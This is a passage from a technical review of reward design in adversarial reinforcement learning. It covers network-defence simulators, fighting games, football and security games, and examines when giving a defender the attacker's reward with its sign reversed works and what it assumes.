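Results were closer in MiniCAGE, a faster version of a popular network-defence simulator. Its network has 13 machines in three sections, and the attacker takes the shortest route from ordinary users' machines to an operational server. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with the simulator's default dense reward, which penalises compromised machines and the use of restoration to recover them. The penalty for an attack that disrupts the server is ten times the penalty for compromising it.

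Defenders trained on the clean-network reward had 1.29 compromised machines on average, compared with 1.41 for the default reward, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. In the worst 5% of cases, the clean-network defenders did worse, with 3.11 compromised machines compared with 2.02. The attacker disrupted the server 0.28 times per episode against the clean-network defenders and 0.03 times against the default ones. Against defenders trained on the combined reward, which explicitly penalises server disruption, it did so 2.56 times.

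Bates and colleagues still prefer the clean-network defenders because those defenders kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, which have the fewest privileges. The attacker gained privileged access to machines in the middle section 1.31 times per episode against the clean-network defenders, compared with 21.80 times against the default defenders. This preference is reasonable for an organisation that wants to limit an intruder's reach, but one that cares mainly about keeping the server running would choose the default defenders.

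When the defenders are scored with the simulator's own reward, the mean and median favour different groups. The default defenders had a better mean, at −0.99 per step against −1.37, but the clean-network defenders had a better median, at −0.97 against −1.09. This is consistent with the clean-network defenders usually doing well but occasionally losing the server and taking a large penalty. Even a measure that is independent of the training reward can depend on a judgement about which losses matter.

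### Fighting games

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a platform for training agents on video fighting games such as Street Fighter II. They abandoned a final-result reward of +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing it, reporting that their baseline algorithms couldn't learn to play well from it, but they give no figures for those attempts. Ding's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), repeats the account.

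For training, Li and colleagues replaced the result with a reward for damage, plus a bonus or penalty at the end:

$$r = \alpha\,[\lambda \times \text{damage dealt} - \text{damage taken} + \text{bonus}].$$

Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 for Street Fighter II because it worked well in practice. This makes the game general-sum and encourages aggression. Ignoring the bonus and the scaling factor $\alpha$, a player who deals 40 points of damage and takes 30 earns 90, while one who deals 20 and takes none earns 60. Each learner maximises its own total rather than its lead over the opponent, so it may prefer the riskier exchange, even though the reward was designed so that the stronger player earns more than the weaker one.

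Agents learned with the dense reward, but they were not hard to beat. Li and colleagues trained agents with five multi-agent methods, starting from a policy already trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They froze the highest-rated agents and trained a challenger against each, as Littman had done with his soccer players. The challengers won between 88% and 100% of rounds on average, depending on the method and the side of the screen. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. Without sparse-reward agents for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of this weakness came from the reward.

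The discount factor may have contributed to the failure of the sparse reward. Li and colleagues used 0.94 in their reported experiments, which multiplies a reward 100 steps away by about 0.002. Each step in Street Fighter II lasts eight video frames, so 100 steps is roughly 13 seconds of play. If they used the same setting with the sparse reward, the result of a round would have had almost no influence on what the agent learned about its opening moves. Straka and colleagues avoided this problem by not discounting.

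### Why the results differ

The rewards that researchers call "sparse" arrive at very different rates. In Generals.io, the reward comes once in several hundred turns, while in Yawning Titan a good defender can earn a reward on all 100 steps of an episode.

| Setting | When the sparse reward arrives | Opponent in training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals.io | Once, at the end | The agent's current self | Games between agents | Shaping ahead after 48 hours; no comparison at full scale |
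| Drone racing | At gates and the ends of laps | None, or another learner | Races | Sparse reward with competition ahead |
| Yawning Titan | On each step with a clean network, for the clean-network reward | Fixed attacker | Compromised machines | Clean-network reward ahead on average, but behind in larger networks when rarely earned |
| MiniCAGE | On each step with a clean network and the attacker still among users' machines | Fixed attacker | Compromised machines, server disruptions | Depends on the measure |
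| Street Fighter II | Once, at the end of a round | Built-in opponents, then other learners | Ratings and trained challengers | Dense reward adopted; no figures for the sparse one |

The sparse rewards that worked best were ones that untrained agents sometimes earned and that increased with better play. Under the total-loss penalty, a defender that can already save a single machine earns no more by playing better. The clean-network reward was harder for untrained defenders to earn when they had to wait for the attacker to do nothing. In Generals.io, training had to begin with the two bases close together so that untrained players could finish games.

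Training time matters most when the reward comes only at the end. In Generals.io, shaping gave a clear advantage after one day of training on one GPU, but a less certain one after two. In network defence, by contrast, the clean-network reward worked within 0.5 to 2.5 million steps. Li and colleagues trained each side for about 46 million to 650 million steps with a dense reward, so slightly longer training would probably not have been enough to overcome the difficulty of learning from the final result in fighting games.

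A dense reward that closely tracks winning can also be enough without a reward for the final result. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes a small competitive game in which agents earned 0.1 for gaining a tile, 0.5 for locking territory, and a final reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. An agent trained without the final reward won 87.1% of its evaluation games, ten percentage points more than one trained with it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be chance, but the agent evidently learned to win without the final reward.

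Of these rewards, the total-loss penalty is closest to the negative of an attacker's outcome reward, because both penalize the defender only when an attack succeeds completely. Bates and colleagues used a fixed attacker, which could not adapt as the defender improved. An attacker that keeps learning might find new ways to succeed, which would give the defender something to learn from again.

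## Training a defender on the attacker's reward with its sign reversed

Some simulators, such as CyberBattleSim, reward only the attacker. To train a defender, a designer could write a separate reward, but would then have to choose checkpoints and weights again. The common alternative is to give the defender the negative of the attacker's reward. If neither reward includes any other terms, the game is zero-sum, and the guarantees that come with a minimax value apply.

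### The procedure

In its basic form, training goes as follows:

1. The attacker observes the network and acts. The environment returns the attacker's reward, $r$.
2. The defender observes the network and acts. The training program gives it a reward of $-r$.
3. The two sides keep taking turns until the episode ends.
4. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the attacker's policy to increase the total of $r$ and the defender's policy to increase the total of $-r$. Then the next batch begins.

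The attacker's and defender's returns are exact opposites only if both learners use the same discount factor. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to break into a server through one of its ports while a defender limited traffic, set traps or closed ports. They defined the attacker's reward as minus the defender's, but used a discount factor of 0.95 for the attacker and 0.90 for the defender. A break-in 20 steps ahead therefore counts for 36% of its full value to the attacker but only 12% to the defender, so the defender has too little incentive to prevent it.

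The lists of rewards also conflict with the definition. The defender loses 40 for closing a port, and the attacker loses 8 for changing its address, but neither list shows a matching gain for the other side. If each penalty affects only the side that incurs it, the game is not zero-sum. If the training program does reverse the sign, the attacker gains 40 whenever the defender closes a port.

### Which rewards count against the defender

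When the sides take turns, the designer has to decide which of the attacker's rewards belong to which defensive action. Suppose the attacker moves first and earns $r_1$, the defender replies, the attacker earns $r_2$, and so on. If each defensive action receives minus the attacker's latest reward, the defender's return from its first action onwards is

$$-r_1 - \gamma r_2 - \gamma^2 r_3 - \cdots$$

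The attacker earned $r_1$ before the defender acted, so the defender's action can't affect it. Including $-r_1$ in the defender's reward doesn't change which action is best, but it adds noise to the estimate of how good the action was. The designer can avoid this noise by waiting for the attacker's next move and giving the defender $-r_2$ for its first action.

A defender that acts less often than the attacker needs a rule for the steps in between. Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, added a defender to a six-machine network in CyberBattleSim. It can act only once every $t_I$ steps, when it may wipe one machine and restore it to its original state. On its turn, it receives minus everything the attacker has earned since its last turn:

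$$r^D_t = -\sum_{i=t-t_I+1}^{t} r^A_i$$

Shashkov and colleagues also changed the attacker's reward so that when the defender wipes a machine, the attacker loses all the reward it has earned there since the last wipe. If two exploits on a machine together earned 100, wiping it gives the attacker −100 and the defender 100. The original simulator gave neither side a reward or penalty for a wipe, so a defender would have benefited only later, when the wipe prevented attacks.

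### A trainable defender for CyberBattleSim

Kunz and colleagues used a simpler rule in MARLon, their 2023 extension of CyberBattleSim. The simulator's original defender did not learn and only wiped machines at random. MARLon's defender can wipe a machine, block or allow a type of traffic, and stop or start a service. It also sees exactly which machines the attacker has infected, which real defenders rarely know.

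After each of its actions, the defender receives the negative of the attacker's last reward. The highest reward it can get is zero, when the attacker gains nothing. Because its reward is never positive, the defender has an incentive to end the episode and stop its losses. If it could do so at will and without penalty, its best policy would be to end every episode immediately.

MARLon ends the episode and deducts 5,000 from the defender's reward if the defender fails to keep 60% of the network available. A trained attacker earned only about 320 in a full episode on an undefended network, so the defender loses far more by ending the episode this way than by letting the attacker in.

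With the penalty, the rewards also no longer sum to zero, because the attacker gains nothing when the defender loses 5,000. When both sides acted at random, the defender broke the rule after about 140 steps. The attacker's average score was 61.2 and the defender's was −5,061.2, which add up to −5,000. Shashkov and colleagues set a similar limit on how many machines can be offline, but they count a violation as a win for the attacker and reward the attacker for it. That keeps the two sides opposed but also gives the attacker a reason to provoke the defender into taking machines offline.

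Many of the commands an untrained agent tries in CyberBattleSim are impossible, such as connecting to a machine with the wrong credentials. MARLon replaces each impossible command with a random valid one. Kunz and colleagues tested three ways to reward the attacker when this happens. They used an undefended network and advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method without PPO's limit on the size of policy updates.

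| Reward after an invalid action | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| A penalty of 1 | 0 |
| Whatever the random replacement earns | 283 |
| Always 0 | 359 |

With a penalty for invalid actions, the attacker never learned to connect to other machines, because most attempts to connect are invalid at first. It kept to actions that were always valid but earned nothing. Kunz and colleagues therefore set the reward for invalid actions to zero.

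These choices have side effects when the sign is reversed. If an attacker loses 1 for every invalid command and the defender receives the opposite, the defender earns 1 each time the attacker issues one. If the defender receives zero whenever its own action is invalid, an invalid action just after a capture would let it avoid the loss. A designer can prevent the first problem by reversing only the rewards for real progress, and the second by subtracting the attacker's gains from the defender's reward whether or not the defender's action was valid.

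### When the defender's mistakes end the attacker's practice

Kunz and colleagues first trained the two sides together, using PPO, and ended the episode whenever the defender broke the availability rule. The trained attacker was weak, which made the defender look excellent. In episodes of 2,000 steps, the attacker scored an average of 6 and the defender −6, but the same attacker also scored 6 on a network with no defender. A random attacker had collected 61.2 in about 140 steps.

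The attacker had little chance to learn. Early in training, the defender kept shutting down too much of the network, which ended the episode and sent the attacker back to the start. By the time the defender had learned to avoid this, it was good enough to keep an unskilled attacker out.

The fix was to keep the penalty but let the episode continue. The attacker then scored 96.4 against its training partner and 309.7 on an undefended network, close to the 320.2 of an attacker that had trained alone. The defender's score fell from −6 to −96.4, but it was now facing a much more capable attacker.

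Kunz and colleagues then tested other combinations over about 25 episodes each. They had trained one defender separately, against an attacker that acted at random.

| Attacker | Defender | Attacker's score, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A2C, trained alone | None | 320.6 ± 34.1 |
| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained against a random attacker | 127.1 ± 52.1 |
| A2C, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 98.5 ± 22.6 |
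| PPO, trained alone | None | 320.2 ± 31.5 |
| PPO, trained alone | PPO, trained jointly | 137.8 ± 51.7 |
| PPO, trained jointly | PPO, trained jointly | 96.4 ± 17.4 |

Both defenders clearly helped. The one from joint training did slightly better against the A2C attacker, but the intervals around 127.1 and 98.5 overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The intervals also don't account for variation between training runs, which can be large.

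Surprisingly, a defender that practiced against a random attacker cut a trained attacker's score by 60%. CyberBattleSim's frequent rewards may explain this. Even a random attacker makes some discoveries and captures, so the defender has losses to prevent from the start.

The paper gives two different scores for what appears to be the same jointly trained attacker on an undefended network, 309.7 in one table and 117.9 in another. If 309.7 is right, joint training produced an attacker as strong as one trained alone, and the defender cut its score by 69%. If 117.9 is right, the attacker was weak and the defender cut its score by only 18%. The lower score better fits Kunz and colleagues' conclusion that joint training benefits defenders but perhaps not attackers.

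### Good scores against weak attackers

Kunz and colleagues recognise the method's main weakness. A defender facing an incompetent attacker gets a nearly perfect reward for doing nothing, so a rising score may only mean that the attacker has got worse.

A better measure is how much the defender reduces the attacker's score compared with no defender. Shashkov and colleagues tracked this difference during training. For MARLon's first pair, the difference is 6 − 6 = 0, so the defender failed to reduce the attacker's score at all, which could not be seen from the defender's own score of −6. The measure still needs a capable attacker, because a defender can barely reduce a score that is already close to zero.

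By this standard, some of Shashkov and colleagues' defenders learned very little. They trained attackers and defenders with several algorithms for 24 hours each, then played every attacker against every defender. The attackers averaged 325 without a defender and 279 against one that acted at random. They averaged 296 against the defender trained with A2C, which therefore did worse than the random one. The best defender, trained by alternating A2C with an evolutionary method, cut the average to 189. The evolutionary method makes random changes to a policy and moves towards the ones that score well. Shashkov and colleagues suggest that A2C struggled because the attacker kept changing. They trained only one network per algorithm, so the ranking could change in another run.

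The early results of Shahid and colleagues are also open to doubt, because the attacker's own random actions may have thwarted its attacks. Shahid and colleagues report that the defender's average reward rose to nearly 60,000 within 200 episodes, while the attacker's fell far below zero, and they take this as evidence that even basic defences work immediately. But both agents choose some actions at random early in training, and the attacker's share of random actions falls more slowly. Under their settings, after 200 episodes the attacker still acts at random 37% of the time and the defender 13%. A break-in takes at least 300 requests from one address, and a random change of address resets the count.

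### Starting where the attacker has a chance

Even a perfect attacker may succeed too rarely to train a defender. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu et al., 2023) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors. If the first player wins $n$ rounds in a row, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. If the first player draws or loses any round, the game ends with zero for both. In equilibrium, both players choose at random in every round, so the first player wins the game with probability $1/3^n$, which is once in 59,049 games for ten rounds.

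The number of samples Littman's minimax-Q needs grows like $3^n$ if every game starts from the first round, but only in proportion to $n$ if training starts with the last round and works backwards. Working backwards turns each round into a single game of rock-paper-scissors in which the prize is the value of the next round, which the algorithm has already learned.

In a larger game, nobody knows in advance which positions to practise. Chen and colleagues store positions from earlier episodes and start new episodes more often from those where the value estimates are still changing or where the two players' estimates disagree. Because the defender's reward is the attacker's with its sign reversed, the defender's value for a position should be minus the attacker's. If the attacker's network predicts 0.6 and the defender's predicts −0.2, at least one of them is wrong, and the position is worth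 more practice. About 30% of episodes still begin from the normal start, so that the agents also learn the full game.

### Defenders in football

Chen and colleagues tested this in Google Research Football, with one team trying to score and the other defending. The defenders receive the attackers' rewards with the sign reversed, so they get −1 for a goal and −0.1 for each checkpoint the attackers reach. The checkpoint penalties give defenders a signal they otherwise lack.

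That signal can favour the wrong defence. Suppose one team presses high up the pitch. It wins the ball immediately in 80% of attacks and concedes a goal in the other 20%. Another team stays back, lets the attackers through all ten regions every time, and concedes in 5% of attacks. Scoring also gives the attackers any checkpoint rewards they have not yet collected, so the defence receives a total of −2 for each attack that ends in a goal. The pressing team's expected reward per attack is −0.4 and the other team's is −1.05, although the pressing team concedes four times as many goals.

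This distortion probably mattered little in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but it could be serious in a full match. *Google Research Football* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, describes two of the three scenarios they used as starting at the edge of the penalty area. The attackers there have already passed most of the regions, so they collect most of the checkpoint rewards almost regardless of what the defenders do.

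Chen and colleagues compared training methods by estimating exploitability, which is how much the players could gain by switching to a best response. It is zero at an equilibrium. With three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, exploitability was 0.83 after ordinary self-play, and choosing the starting positions reduced it to 0.45. In the simplest scenario, the figures were 0.48 and 0.35, but the self-play runs varied widely. Each figure is an average of three runs of 300 or 400 million steps, and none is close to zero. The figures combine attack and defence, so they do not show how good the defenders were on their own.

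Other football researchers have given defenders their own reward. For *SLICR*, Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026) needed a range of defences to train an attacker against. Their defending teams earn 1 for winning the ball, lose 1 for conceding and get 0 for any other ending. With a sign-reversed reward for goals, they would have earned the same for winning the ball as for an attack that ran out of time.

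A reward based only on goals can also credit the wrong player. *Embedding Contextual Information through Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) describes training four defenders against six attackers controlled by the simulator's built-in AI. The researchers made the goalkeeper stand still on the goal line, because a good save by an active goalkeeper would have spared the defenders the penalty for allowing the shot. They also added a reward at every step for how promising the position was, so the defenders' reward did not depend on goals alone.

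### Practising against more than one attacker

The designer also has to choose what the attacker does while the defender learns. Against a fixed attacker, the defender learns a best response to that attacker only. Kunz and colleagues saw signs of this in later tests, where a defender trained against a PPO attacker did well against it but poorly against an A2C attacker.

In alternating training, one side learns while the other stays frozen, and then they swap. Each stage is a stable problem, but the sequence may never settle, as with deterministic policies in matching pennies. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove in *PATROL* that this kind of repeated retraining can fail to converge even in simple zero-sum games. In joint training, both sides update continually, so neither can adapt fully to an opponent that is about to change, but each also learns from data that keeps changing.

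A pool of opponents makes it harder for the defender to rely on one attacker's habits. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game where two players secretly compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. At each step, a player can seize the resource, check who controls it, or wait. A player gains 1 for each step in control, and loses 1 for each check and 2 for each seizure. One player's losses are not added to the other's reward, so the game is general-sum, and the experiment is evidence about opponent pools but not about reversing the sign.

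Cadet and colleagues wrote five scripted attackers and trained several defenders against them. One defender faced the attackers one after another, and another faced a random mix of all five. Others trained more against the attackers that were hardest for them, and a game counted as a win only if the defender had controlled the resource for more than 50% or 70% of the time. The researchers then tested the defenders against seven attackers that had not appeared in training.

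| Training | Average reward against the five training attackers | Average reward against seven unseen attackers |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Random mix | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Harder attackers more often, 50% target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Harder attackers more often, 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

Specialist defenders, each trained against a single attacker, averaged 40.0 against the attackers they had trained on. A general defender earned somewhat less reward against known attackers but could handle all of them. Against unseen attackers, defenders trained on a random mix of attackers scored nearly twice as high as those trained on attackers in sequence. Choosing opponents by difficulty raised the score further with the 50% target but not with the 70% target.

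The seven unseen attackers were the training scripts with different timing. Six acted at longer intervals than the originals, which should make them easier to resist. The seventh attacked in longer bursts, and every defender had its worst result against it, with the best scoring only 4.2. The test shows that a pool helps with small variations, but it provides little evidence about an attacker with a new plan.

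Adding earlier versions of the defender to the pool didn't help. The defender learned to check constantly and retake the resource immediately after losing it, which led to stalemates against its past versions and worse results against the scripts. Cadet and colleagues expect self-play to be more useful in games with more options.

Researchers can also vary opponents by training them on different rewards. The defending teams in SLICR receive small bonuses for staying deep, holding a middle line or pressing the ball. For two of its scenarios, Rafieioskouei and colleagues reserved ten teams for testing, trained them with a different algorithm, and gave three of them a style that never appeared in training. This is a harder test than a change of timing. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) takes a similar approach to full matches.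 It uses several shaped rewards to build a first set of policies, then trains the main agent on the scoring reward alone against a league of opponents, to avoid restricting how the agent learns to win.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Training against a pool of attackers prepares the defender only for the attackers in that pool, whereas an equilibrium policy would guarantee it at least the minimax value against any attacker. In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) tried to train an equilibrium policy directly, using the network scenario on which MiniCAGE is based.

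The method is close to Littman's minimax-Q but uses neural networks instead of tables. One network estimates the return for every pair of attacker and defender actions. The training program then solves the resulting matrix game and moves both policies towards the solution. To keep training stable, it estimates the value of the next state from the agents' current policies rather than from the equilibrium, as minimax-Q does.

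The guarantee doesn't strictly apply to this procedure, because the program solves each matrix game using both sides' observations, while each policy sees only its own side's. The defender may have to act the same way in two situations with different equilibria because it can't tell them apart. Copying the solutions on average may not produce an equilibrium of the game the agents actually play.

The results are also hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues tested the trained defender against a single scripted attacker that takes the shortest route to the target server. The defender's reward over 1,000 steps averaged about −5,663, with a standard deviation of 4,350. They write that their policies outperform a heuristic baseline, but they give no score for any other defender. The attacker disrupted the server an average of 107 times per episode. Xie and colleagues describe these disruptions as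 a sign of the defender's growing offensive ability, but they define a disruption as a successful action by the attacker. They also didn't test the defender against a newly trained attacker, so it is unknown whether the defender has the robustness expected at an equilibrium.

### Training an attacker on the defender's reward

Xie and colleagues' simulator rewards the defender, so they reversed the sign to get the attacker's reward. A designer can do the same in any environment with a single agent and a reward. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues did this for simulated robots in 2017, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The robot earns the usual reward for moving well, and an adversary that pushes it with small forces receives the opposite. The two train alternately. The aim is to prepare the robot for conditions absent from its training, such as a heavier body or a slippery floor, and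 the trained robots handled such changes better than robots trained without an adversary. The designer has to limit the forces, because a robot would learn nothing from an adversary that could knock it over every time. This is the reverse of the weak-attacker problem.

Training an opponent on a reversed reward can also reveal a finished agent's weaknesses. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze trained agents from the physical contests of Bansal and colleagues and used PPO to train an opponent against each one, rewarding it when the victim lost. The opponent treated the victim as part of its environment and couldn't directly change the victim's observations or network. Some of these opponents won without learning to play properly. In a game where a blocker has to stop a runner, the blocker fell to the ground and moved in a way that made the runner fall too.

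Guo and colleagues consider that attack's win rates low overall and describe a stronger attack. It adds a reward for changing the victim's actions, measured by comparing them with and without the attacker present. The attacker can earn this added reward without winning, so its total reward is not just the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

In 2023, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a Go attacker that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that had learned mainly through self-play and was far stronger than any human. Amateur players could beat the attacker. Self-play had made KataGo very strong against good opponents, but its strategy was still too far from an equilibrium to be safe against opponents that played in unusual ways.

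Network defenders have similar weaknesses. For her master's thesis, *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained a defender that did well against the scripted attackers in its simulator. She then froze the defender and trained a new attacker against it. Against the new attacker, the defender's ability to protect the most important server fell by over 40%.

Guo and colleagues report that retraining a victim against the attacker that beat it works against that attacker, but that a new attacker trained against the retrained victim can win again. They therefore look for an equilibrium policy, because its guarantee holds even against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. They prove that their method approaches an equilibrium as training continues, and report that its policies resist these attacks better than policies from self-play. The proof applies only in the limit, so it gives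 no bound on how much an attacker could still gain when training stops. In practice, the defender's designer has to estimate that by training new attackers against the defender.

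## What reversing the sign assumes about the two sides

If the training program gives the defender minus the attacker's reward and nothing else, the training game is zero-sum by definition. But the owner of a real network may lose more or less than an intruder gains, in which case a defender that plays the training game perfectly may serve the owner badly.

Reversing the sign makes five assumptions about the real conflict:

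1. The owner cares about nothing except the attacker's reward.
2. Everything in the attacker's reward is a loss to the owner.
3. Real attackers want what the simulated attacker is rewarded for.
4. There are exactly two sides.
5. The training program can read the attacker's reward.

### When two sides count as opposed

The two sides' payoffs don't have to cancel exactly. If a break-in is worth 1 to the attacker and gives the owner a loss of 500, dividing the owner's losses by 500 doesn't change which policies the owner prefers. A fixed loss that the owner suffers whatever happens doesn't change the owner's preferences either.

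Game theorists call a two-player game *strictly competitive* if every change of strategies that raises one player's expected payoff lowers the other's, and every change that leaves one payoff the same leaves the other the same too. The strategies can be random. Robert Aumann wrote in 1987 that these games are just zero-sum games with the payoffs on different scales, but he gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, supplied one in 2009. If the attacker's payoff is $A$, the defender's payoff in a strictly competitive game must be

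$$-\lambda A + \mu,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number and $\mu$ is any constant. The post *zero sum is a misnomer* describes the same condition as a picture. If each outcome is a point, with one player's payoff on each axis, all the points lie on a line that slopes downwards.

Reversing the sign assumes that the two sides have opposite preferences over gambles as well as over certain outcomes. Suppose a laptop is worth 1 to the attacker and a database is worth 2, while the owner's loss is 1 for the laptop and 10 for the database. The two sides rank these outcomes in opposite orders, since the attacker would rather take the database and the owner would rather lose the laptop. But both prefer the certain theft of the laptop to a 40% chance that the database is stolen, because that gamble is worth only 0.8 to the attacker and gives the owner an average loss of 4. A defender trained on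 the reversed reward would treat the database as only twice as important as the laptop, rather than ten times.

The proof also uses random strategies. In a strictly competitive game, the attacker's best outcome must be the defender's worst, and vice versa. Adler and colleagues rescale the attacker's gain and the defender's loss so that both run from 0 to 1 between those two outcomes. If the rescaled numbers differed anywhere, there would be an outcome where they differed most. The players could mix their strategies between the two extremes until the attacker's expected gain equaled its gain in that outcome. Because the game is strictly competitive, the defender's expected loss would have to match as well, so the difference in the mixture would equal the maximum. But the difference in a mixture is an average that includes an extreme outcome, where the difference is zero, so it must be smaller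 than the maximum. The rescaled numbers must therefore agree everywhere.

This proof covers games with finitely many actions. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) extended the result to any game in which players can mix their strategies and the payoff of a mixture is the average of the payoffs of its parts.

### A defence that costs more than it saves

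In the example with two routes, the attacker's best route succeeds 30% of the time against a defender that monitors. With the sign reversed, the defender gets an average reward of −0.3 for monitoring and 0 for shutting the network down, so it learns to shut the network down.

The owner also loses 0.5 from a shutdown. If the owner loses 1 from a break-in, monitoring has an expected payoff of −0.3 and shutting down has a payoff of −0.5, so monitoring is better. If the loss from a shutdown were below 0.3, shutting down would be better, and the defender trained on the reversed reward would make the right choice even though its reward omits that loss.

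In many games, such as chess, a player's moves do no harm outside the game, so the result can cover everything the player cares about. But in network defence, wiping a machine or blocking traffic usually interrupts somebody's work. Leaving these interruptions out of the defender's reward matters when they do more harm than the prevented attacks would have done.

To include the cost, the designer also needs to know how much a break-in costs the owner, because the best action depends on the relative size of the two costs. If a break-in costs 2 instead of 1, monitoring has an expected payoff of −0.6, and shutting down is better. A designer who only reverses the sign doesn't need this figure.

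### Rewards for the attacker that are not losses

The attacker's reward may include checkpoints that do the owner no harm. Suppose the attacker with two routes earns 0.2 per checkpoint and 1 for success, and the defender can block one route completely. When open, the direct route is worth 0.5 to the attacker and the side route is worth 0.6, even though the side route never leads to a break-in. If the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's, the defender blocks the side route 6/11 of the time and the direct route 5/11 of the time at equilibrium.

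An intruder who only wants to get in can then take the direct route, find it open 55% of the time, and succeed in about 16% of attempts. If the reward had counted only success, the defender would have blocked the direct route every time and no attack would have succeeded. The mistake in the attacker's reward has therefore also affected what the defender learned. A potential-based reward that ends at zero would avoid this.

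Real simulators use similar rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) trained defenders in Cyberwheel, a network simulator with a scripted attacker. The attacker's standard reward is 1 for checking which machines are available, 2 for scanning a machine's ports, 5 for gathering further information, 10 for moving to another machine, 20 for gaining higher privileges and 50 for achieving its final aim, such as stealing data. If a designer reversed the sign of these rewards, the defender would lose as many points for 25 port scans as for one theft.

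Penalising the defender for scans can be justified because scans often come before something worse, so the penalty gives the defender early feedback. But it also gives the defender a reason to spend effort on scans that lead to nothing worse. Mukherjee and colleagues made one sensible exception to plain sign reversal, which was to reward the defender when the attacker hits a decoy while still penalising it for attacks on real machines. With plain reversal, the defender would lose reward whenever the attacker earned something for attacking a decoy.

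Reversing the sign turns any penalty on the attacker into a reward for the defender, as it does with the penalty for invalid commands. This does no harm in a game with a single simultaneous move, because the defender cannot affect whether it receives the reward. In a longer game, the defender can affect how many exploits the attacker tries. If the attacker loses 1 point for each exploit and gains 10 for a capture, a defender that lets the attacker in after 12 attempts earns 12 − 10 = 2, more than it would earn by discouraging the attack at the start. A well-trained attacker would not give up 12 points to gain 10, but one that is still learning might.

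### What real attackers want

Mukherjee and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for attackers with different styles. An aggressive attacker tries to do damage quickly, even if this makes detection more likely, while a stealthy one advances slowly and tries to keep its access. In the aggressive version, checking for available machines earns an immediate reward of 5 and a recurring reward of 2, instead of a one-time reward of 1. Reversing the sign would give the defender a different reward for each style of attacker, although the owner loses the same amount from a stolen database either way.

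*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studied how much such differences matter. In a *security game*, a defender spreads a limited number of guards over a set of targets, and an attacker chooses one target. The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether it has a guard. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Police at Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have used systems based on this model.

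According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the deployed games are not zero-sum. For example, an attacker may care about an attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Both sides can also gain when the attacker switches from a well-guarded, sensitive target to an unguarded one of little value to the defender.

Yet reversing the sign gives the right defence in these games. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's equilibrium strategies stay the same if we replace the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's. In equilibrium, the defender places its guards so that the attacker's best target is worth as little as possible to the attacker. This calculation uses only the attacker's payoffs. The defender's own payoffs affect how the attacker randomises.

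In one of their examples, the defender has one guard for targets A, B and C. The attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and 0 for hitting a guarded one. The defender gets 1 for catching the attacker at A, 2 at B and 3 at C, and 0 if the attack succeeds. The defender's only equilibrium strategy is to guard each target a third of the time, both in this game and after sign reversal. The attacker chooses A, B and C with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 in the original game, but with equal probabilities after reversal.

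The theorem supports sign reversal even when the two sides value the targets differently, but its conditions are narrow. It applies only when deploying guards doesn't lower the defender's payoff, which excludes defences such as the shutdown. It also requires that the attacker can hit only one target. Suppose instead that the attacker can hit both of two targets and the defender has one guard. The guard would save the defender 1 at the first target or 2 at the second, and would reduce the attacker's payoff by 1 at either. The defender should guard the second target, but a defender trained on the reversed reward has no reason to prefer it.

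An attacker may also watch the defence before choosing a target. If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best strategy against such an attacker is still an equilibrium strategy. Air marshals don't naturally meet this condition because they have to fly complete round trips. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. When the attacker could hit only one target, the defender's best strategy under observation failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of games.

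### Preparing for the worst case

The main argument for sign reversal is that it prepares the defender for the worst case. A minimax strategy limits the attacker's expected reward to the value of the game, whatever the attacker does. If that reward accurately measures the owner's losses, the designer does not need to know the attacker's motives.

If the reward instead measures what attackers want, the guarantee doesn't limit the owner's losses in the same way. In the example with three targets, an attacker that always chooses A meets a guard a third of the time, so the defender's expected payoff is 1/3. The defender could secure an expected payoff of 6/11 against any attacker by guarding A, B and C with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, but an attacker at C would then succeed 82% of the time instead of 67%.

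Preparing for the owner's worst possible loss can be wasteful, because it may mean guarding against an attack that nobody wants to make. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with two targets and one guard:

| | First target, guarded | First target, unguarded | Second target, guarded | Second target, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Attacker's payoff | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

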